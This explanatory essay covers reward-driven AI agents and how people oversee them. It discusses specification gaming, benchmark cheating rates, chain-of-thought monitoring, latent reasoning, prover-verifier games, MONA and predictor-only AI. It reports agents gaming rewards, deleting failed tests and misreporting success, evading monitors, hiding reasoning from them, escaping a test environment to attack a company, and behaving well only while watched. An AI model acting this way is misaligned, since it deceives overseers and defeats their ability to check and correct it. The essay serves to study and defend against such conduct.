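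*r*(*t*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*g*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₘ*g*ₘ(*t*)

Each *g* is a measurement and each *w* is the weight it gets. The two levels are then

- lower level: *π*\*(*w*) = the policy *π* that maximises E[Σ *r*(*t*)]
- upper level: *w*\* = the weights *w* that maximise E[*F*] when the agent follows *π*\*(*w*)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and *F* is the user's feedback. The agent gets a reward at every moment, while the user comments only now and then, so Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human data could support a great deal of learning without people.

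In their example, a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. They don't give weights, so suppose each day's reward is steps in thousands, plus hours of sleep, minus a tenth of the resting heart rate.

| Situation | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 | 7 | 70 | 6 |
| After months of good advice | 9,000 | 7.5 | 65 | 10 |
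| Good advice plus a drug that slows the heart | 9,000 | 7.5 | 55 | 11 |
| Step tracker attached to a paint shaker | 30,000 | 7 | 70 | 30 |

The paint shaker example comes from *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents good motives. The shaker earns three times as much reward as good advice, but the user would notice 30,000 steps on a day spent at home and complain. The upper level would then lower the weight on steps. At a tenth of the original weight, the shaker still earns 3 and good advice earns 1.9. Good advice earns more only when the weight is below about 0.05, which leaves the agent little reason to encourage walking. A neural network could find a better fix, such as counting steps only when the heart rate rises with them.

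The use of the drug is harder to correct. The drug lowers the resting heart rate without making the user any fitter, but a user who sees the number improve may well be pleased, and their feedback would then reinforce its use. The upper level therefore corrects only what users notice and dislike. Wen and colleagues studied this weakness in people who rate chatbots' answers. It is probably milder here, since the user has months to see the results instead of a few minutes to judge an argument.

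### What Silver and Sutton claim and concede

Silver and Sutton expect agents that never stop learning to have safety benefits beyond being slowed by the time experiments take. Such an agent could adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, while a fixed system might carry on as before. It could also recognise that its behaviour was distressing people, and change it. They apply this to the well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. People would show concern long before that, they argue, and the reward function would change in response. Similarly, people already set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system.

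They concede that this comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that learning from experience will increase some risks. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't want to claim to have the answers, and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

Adaptability could help or hurt, depending on what the agent is trying to achieve, so it isn't by itself a reason to expect good behaviour. An agent that can work around broken hardware can presumably work around an off switch too. An agent that recognises distress could stop causing it, or could stop the user from showing it.

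### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. But he thinks their plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while it has to and does not care whether people live or die.

Byrnes starts with specification gaming. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted. Anthropic describes an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game with rewards at checkpoints along the course. It never finished the race, because it scored more by circling the checkpoints forever. Byrnes's examples involve far more capable agents. A fitness agent could force its user to exercise without end. An agent that has five years to help somebody pass a Spanish exam could bribe the examiner, or gather money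 all over the world in case it helped with the lessons.

Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help. Suppose the reward can draw on 100 signals, and feedback chooses among all the ways to combine them. If every combination rewards something dangerous, even a clever method of choosing can't find a safe one in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". Making the feedback itself the reward fails too, because an agent can get good feedback by threatening or deceiving the person who gives it.

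Byrnes gives examples but no proof for the claim that every combination is dangerous, and he invites people to write a reward function that he can't break. The claim also assumes a very powerful agent. A fitness program that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, though it might recommend the drug.

His next premise is that a correct reward can still teach the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, running to the right and looking for the coin fitted the training equally well. The agent learned to run to the right, which wasn't the goal its designers intended.

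Byrnes explains why this matters more for an agent that plans. Such an agent judges plans using a learned estimate of future reward, much as AlphaGo Zero used its *v*, because the actual reward arrives only after it acts. Training makes the estimate accurate in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the estimate may be wrong. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because of values they have learned, even though the drug would give them pleasure. Some alcoholics even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but it would be a problem for a programmer if an agent similarly rewrote its own reward function because it preferred the goals it already had.

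If a plan works out badly, the reward that follows will correct the agent's estimate for next time. That is enough for most mistakes, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent to a computer that its developers don't control.

Developers get around both problems today by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. A developer who saw the boat going in circles could move the checkpoints and train the agent again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a good while and to produce impressive, profitable agents.

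Byrnes thinks retraining will stop working once agents plan well enough to take the developers into account. An agent that wants something its developers would object to will treat retraining as one more obstacle to plan around, and the simplest way to do that is to behave well while anyone is watching. There might be warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but he expects developers to train those away too and think they have solved the problem.

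### Whether developers must solve gaming anyway

A reader of Byrnes's post replied that developers may have to solve most of specification gaming just to get extreme capabilities out of reinforcement learning, because an agent that fakes its test results is useless to a customer. If the reader is right, the companies with the most capable agents will also have the tools to make agents do what people ask. Byrnes partly agreed. He expected developers to train flagrant lying out of the language models of the time without any new ideas, but he, Silver and Sutton have in mind future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger role.

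The reply has merit, because gaming spoils products and companies have a strong financial incentive to prevent it. But customers can only complain about failures they can detect, so a company would lose sales over the paint shaker sooner than over the heart drug. The reader also set aside the problem of wrongly generalised goals, which a better reward function doesn't remove.

Silver and Sutton could answer that people don't need a perfect reward function at the start, because an agent will be able to game its reward long before it can hide that it is doing so. On this view, if corrections during that period give the agent decent goals, its later skill at planning is harmless. The dispute seems to be mainly about whether corrections can give it those goals. A correction can teach an agent not to cheat, or only not to cheat in ways that people detect, and the agent will behave the same either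 way in every case that people check. Silver and Sutton offer no method for making sure that agents learn the first lesson, though Byrnes has no proof that they will learn the second.

Byrnes argues that human brains also learn by reinforcement, with rewards for things like food and penalties for pain, yet most people care about others. He takes this as evidence that a solution probably exists. He attributes this concern for others to innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write as a reward function.

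### How often current agents cheat

Tests of today's agents can show how much progress developers have made. These tests mostly measure whether a finished model exploits flaws in the tasks people give it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from gaming during training, though gaming during training may often cause it.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published one such test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models on 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

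| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

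Small differences in the table mean little, since Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. Large differences suggest that cheating depends a lot on how a developer trains its models. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, as the reader who replied to Byrnes would predict. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the low scores probably don't come from training on the answers.

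Other tests are less reassuring. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on computer security problems. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. According to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert.

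AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats the rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was no substitute for the monitor, because when researchers asked whether they had cheated, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder reports that AISI also warned that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often. A falling rate could therefore mean that models are cheating less or that the monitor is missing more of it.

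Cheating also happens in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained a severe evasion of monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

The most serious case also came in July 2026, during a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Faisal writes that OpenAI agents escaped their sealed-off test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages to find ways to deceive the program that scored them. As in Byrnes's scenario, the agents got around the barriers between them and a high score, but here people found out, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack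 that same month.

### When cheating spreads

An agent that cheats on tests may also misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened with a model that had learned to game coding tasks. Faisal describes a similar result that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misbehaviour.

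If so, a flawed reward for one task can damage an agent's conduct in others, so gaming the reward is more dangerous than a few wrong answers would be. This also complicates Silver and Sutton's hope of correcting rewards gradually, because the agent may have learned something broader from a flawed reward before anyone fixes it.

These studies reveal less about agents trained without human data, because their models had all learned from human text first. That text might even be why cheating spread to other bad behaviour. People who cheat in stories and news reports often lie and steal as well, so a model that learns to cheat may start to act like that kind of person in other ways. An agent that had never read anything would have no such character to imitate. It might cheat only on the one task, or it might learn a general habit of seeking reward by any means, and the Anthropic results can't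 show which.

An AI system doesn't need human text to learn to game its reward. A boat that goes in circles, for example, is following its score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts by machine learning researchers of surprising AI behaviour, many of them about reinforcement learning. In one, an AI system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both discoveries and exploits, since each is a high-scoring action that nobody expected. On that view, AlphaGo's move 37 and the circling boat differ mainly in whether the score measured what people wanted.

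### Human text as a source of values

Some people see pretraining on human text as a safety measure in itself. Byrnes gives the best argument for this, although he doesn't expect language models to lead to the most powerful AI. If an agent that learns only from reward watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns what queueing leads to, and it will join the queue only if getting ice cream is already one of its goals. Nothing it sees gives it a reason to respect the queue. Byrnes argues that pretraining, by contrast, makes a model imitate people's polite replies whether or not it has any goals. He therefore takes a language model's kindness mostly at face value, with some caveats, but would assume that an agent trained only on reward was pretending to be kind.

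Training on human text also lets developers guide a model with written rules. If they write rules about honesty, a model trained on millions of pages about lying will have some grasp of what the rules mean. AlphaZero, which learned from self-play without any text, could not have used such rules.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well a model keeps to written rules when rewards favor breaking them. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on a "constitution" that told it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. After this training, the model refused harmful requests even when the researchers disguised them as mathematics problems, which the original model sometimes answered.

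Then they rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering the disguised requests. Halfway through, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training, but by the end the rates differed little. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself evidently didn't cause the delay. In another experiment, the models practised on programming tasks with loopholes. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when some of their training still rewarded following the constitution.

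The rules did change how the models reasoned, by giving them material for excuses. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. A model can evidently sound conscientious without acting that way. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

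After learning to cheat at programming, the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble the programming ones, so some of the training survived. But this result comes from one small model, and a larger one might keep following more of its rules or produce better justifications for breaking them.

Human text also contains plenty of bad examples. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios. People have written a lot about sabotage and fraud. Leaving that text out of training wouldn't remove the danger, because an agent that gains from deceiving people can discover deceit for itself. But it would need more practice, and its first attempts might be clumsier, which would give people a better chance to notice them.

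Skills learned from human text can also make it harder for a model to learn to be safe. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. The models earned high rewards but failed the safety goal, and reinforcement learning didn't correct them. They were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, so they settled on it before they came across the safe one, which a beginner making random moves might have found.

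Human text probably makes an agent safer at the start of reinforcement learning, when most of its behaviour still comes from imitation. The advantage is likely to shrink as rewards shape more of what the agent does, and Khursheed and colleagues saw much of it disappear within 120 training steps. A direct test would compare two equally capable agents, only one of which had learned from people. So far, the agents that have learned without people have mastered board games and similar tasks, which give them no opportunity to commit fraud.

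## What it costs to keep a system's reasoning and plans open to people

Human text also gives a model a language to reason in, and people can read that language. Many safety researchers fear that heavier training on rewards will take this advantage away. Their fear rests on an argument:

1. Rewarding a system only for its results makes it more capable.
2. The same training leaves it free to reason and plan in ways that people can't follow.
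3. People can't correct in time what they can't follow.

If all of this is true, developers have to accept a less capable system to keep it correctable. The claim about capability has good support, from AlphaZero to the systems that prove theorems, but the other claims are less certain. A system that is free to abandon human language may have no reason to do so, and people sometimes correct things they don't understand, as when they restart a frozen computer. The argument also doesn't establish how much less capable the system would be.

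### Why written reasoning helps overseers

Most leading language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AISI and elsewhere, describes this text as a new opportunity for safety. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read it and flag a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack". The text can also show why a model took an action that looks innocent. A bank transfer looks the same whether the user or a malicious web page asked for it, but one model wrote that it was sending money because a website had told it to.

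Some of this openness is only a habit that training could remove. But on hard problems a model may have to write out its reasoning. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only as a written token. A model with 100 layers can carry out about 100 operations in sequence without writing anything, so a longer sequence has to pass through the text. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each of which builds on the one before, the sequence can be up to 100,000 operations long.

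Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch a bad plan. The model might write down only the harmless parts, or gradually start using words in ways people can't understand. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, also take little thought. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one layer of safety among several, and ask developers to track how well it works on each new model.

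Models have since become much better at reasoning without writing out their steps. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

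In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations for monitoring models' reasoning were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. A scheme that takes weeks of planning probably still requires written notes, but monitors can count on seeing the reasoning in a shrinking range of tasks.

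### Reasoning in vectors

Silver and Sutton regard human language as a constraint that a learning system should be free to drop. A model that can write tokens and read them back can in principle run any algorithm, but so can many other kinds of machine, and English is very unlikely to be the best medium for all of them. They write that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist" and suggest that a system could discover these by learning from experience how to think.

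A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most 17 bits of information. To choose that token, the model computes a list of numbers, or vector, in its last layer. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Writing a token therefore passes only a tiny part of the last layer's result back to the first layer. (Much of the rest may be useless, so the real loss could be far smaller.)

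In *latent reasoning*, a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them in words. One method feeds the vector from the last layer back in as the next input. Another sends the vectors through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Both allow longer sequences of operations without any text, and a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step usually commits to one. Korbak and colleagues cite early work on such designs by Hao and colleagues (2024) and Geiping and colleagues (2025). In Hao's experiments on logic puzzles that require exploring several branches, a small model that reasoned in vectors did better than one that wrote out its steps, but it did worse on school arithmetic.

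Leading developers may be moving toward models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. That would make it hard to tell whether the improvement in safety is real, because monitors would see less of what the models are doing.

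Silver and Sutton's own example of non-human thinking is less worrying, because reasoning can be foreign to people and still be open to inspection. They write that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Lean, a proof-checking program, can still check its proofs.

### Google's accidental experiment

Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, even when they write about cheating. It gave an example of why in October 2026, when it published its safety work on the model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the safety work, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full report.

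During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the run began with 1,000 shortcuts and their number also grew by 26%, the shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. On these assumptions, the penalty roughly quadrupled the cheating hidden from a monitor and hardly reduced the rest. The much larger drop in vocabulary may mean that the model still mentioned most shortcuts, but more briefly.

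In a comparable Google run, the penalty was calculated without access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is evidence, though from one small run, that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. Because the comparison run still trained on rewards, it also counts against the idea that training on results is enough to make a model's reasoning unreadable. A longer run might turn out differently, though. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models drifted away from legible English when they were rewarded only for outcomes.

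Some training may make reasoning more open. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training objective that made models easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, the reasoning contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor misreads clear text. Omission is the most serious, because no improvement to the monitor can recover information that isn't there. The paper does not establish how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

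Developers also need to measure what they are trying to preserve. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking another language model to grade written reasoning for legibility and coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer is in the text. This takes few resources, but a model could get full marks by writing a complete and readable justification even if it reached its answer in some other way.

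### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right needs a clear solution in which any mistake would be visible, even if it isn't the model's actual reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write such solutions, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers began by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. With so little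 time, some of those errors may reflect the extra length.

The alternative was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousand times less computing in pretraining. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.

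In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover works out that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that is easy to spot. Two rounds later, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father was 75. The arithmetic was right, but the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. The verifier trains on such tricks in the next round, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding new ones. The helpful prover gains most from solutions that are hard to confuse with fake ones.

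By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover was considerably better at mathematics. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone, a loss of about 20 percentage points called the *legibility tax*.

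The method may not extend easily to systems far more capable than people. When the verifier had ten thousand times less computing than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. The training also needs correct answers, which aren't available for problems that nobody can solve.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easy to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to be right, and the translator rewrites its solution to be easy to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, the translator 56.9%, and a single prover trained with the older method 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge. They used small models, and they point out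 that the older method might have done better if the prover could have reasoned before writing its solution.

This approach resembles what happened with the Riemann proof. Claude and Alpöge first found an argument that nobody could read, and other people and models then shortened and explained it. Nobody had to make the original search legible. Waiting for an explanation does little harm when the result is a theorem, but an agent that acts before anyone has explained its reasoning may already have done damage.

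### Plans that an overseer can foresee

A plan may be harmful even if each step looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way to stop agents from learning such plans even when nobody can recognise them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action at time *t* by the sum of the reward it gets now and the rewards that follow:

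*r*(*t*) + *γr*(*t* + 1) + *γ*²*r*(*t* + 2) + …

The number *γ*, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent can therefore learn to do something useless now because it pays off later. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, *A*(*t*):

*r*(*t*) + *A*(*t*)

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much the agent's action will help in future, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

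In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for a program that passed them. If the task were to return the largest number in a list, the model could write varied tests, or it could write tests in which the largest number is always 5. A program that always returns 5 would pass the second set. The table gives illustrative rewards.

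| | Varied tests | Tests whose answer is always 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct tests | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the choice of tests according to the total reward, including the reward for later work, so the model learns to choose easy tests. MONA reinforces that choice only according to the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 whether they are easy or hard. The model therefore has no incentive to choose tests that make its later work easier, even though the overseer never noticed that trick.

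The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones, so in this experiment the restriction didn't reduce any performance that people wanted. The setup was artificial, though, because the researchers had instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

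A second experiment shows more clearly how a system can hide its reasoning. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor missed it. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

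In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Hidden reasoning can therefore arise even without pressure from a monitor.

Training with MONA means giving up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because its purpose surprised people. The eventual win couldn't have made up for an overseer's disapproval of the move. The same would apply to a research programme whose early experiments look pointless.

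MONA still allows steps that people wouldn't have thought of but can recognise as good, especially if the agent explains them. But the agent could also use an explanation to talk the overseer into approving a bad step. An overseer could instead judge each step by simulating what follows, which would allow moves like AlphaGo's move 37. When Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan experiment, the hidden use of nationality came back.

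MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step. A model could still read its tests and write a program that lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

### A system that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues would remove the plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action is dangerous, or to help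 build more capable AI safely.

A predictor can still influence the world. If a bank's customers believe a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to choose self-fulfilling ones. The paper therefore suggests using a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, and asking *counterfactual* questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the answer.

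In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The paper offers arguments for it but doesn't measure how much ability a system would lose by not acting.

Discovery requires choosing experiments, but that choice can be partly turned into a prediction, which doesn't require an agent that chooses and acts. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In experiment A, the first theory gives a sample a 90% chance of glowing and the second gives it 10%. In experiment B, the chances are 60% and 50%. The expected reduction in uncertainty is about 0.53 bits for A and 0.007 bits for B, where 1 bit would show for certain which theory is right. A system with no goals can calculate this, and a person can then decide whether to run experiment A.

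How much that person slows the work depends on the experiment. If a drug trial takes five years, a week spent choosing it hardly matters. But AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, and a person who approved one game a minute would need about 84 years. A laboratory could save this time by letting a program run whichever experiment the predictor ranked highest, but the predictor and the program together would then be an agent. Someone also has to propose the experiments before the predictor can rank them, and if the system does that too, people may end up approving a plan that is not really theirs.

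### Where better checking removes the cost

The clearest measurement of the trade-off is the legibility tax, which was measured on school mathematics. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the older method reduced accuracy by about 35 percentage points and a separate translator reduced it by almost none, so the tax is at least partly a product of the training method. Nobody has comparable figures for the larger losses. In a leading model, latent reasoning may be much more efficient than written reasoning, and MONA may rule out many discoveries as good as move 37, but the evidence for both is mostly argument and a few examples.

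If developers can reliably check a system's results, they may not need to keep its reasoning open to people. AlphaGo could use a move that nobody understood because the rules of Go determined who had won. A theorem prover can reason in any form as long as the proof checker Lean accepts its proof. Better automatic checkers would make this possible for other kinds of work, and methods such as debate might do the same where a person has to judge the result.

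Checking a system's result doesn't show what the system did to get it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to score well on a benchmark, and the attack would have happened even if every answer had been correct. A system that can only output a proof can safely reason in private. But when an agent has access to other people's computers, readable reasoning may be the only warning before it does damage, so keeping its reasoning readable is probably worth a substantial loss of ability.
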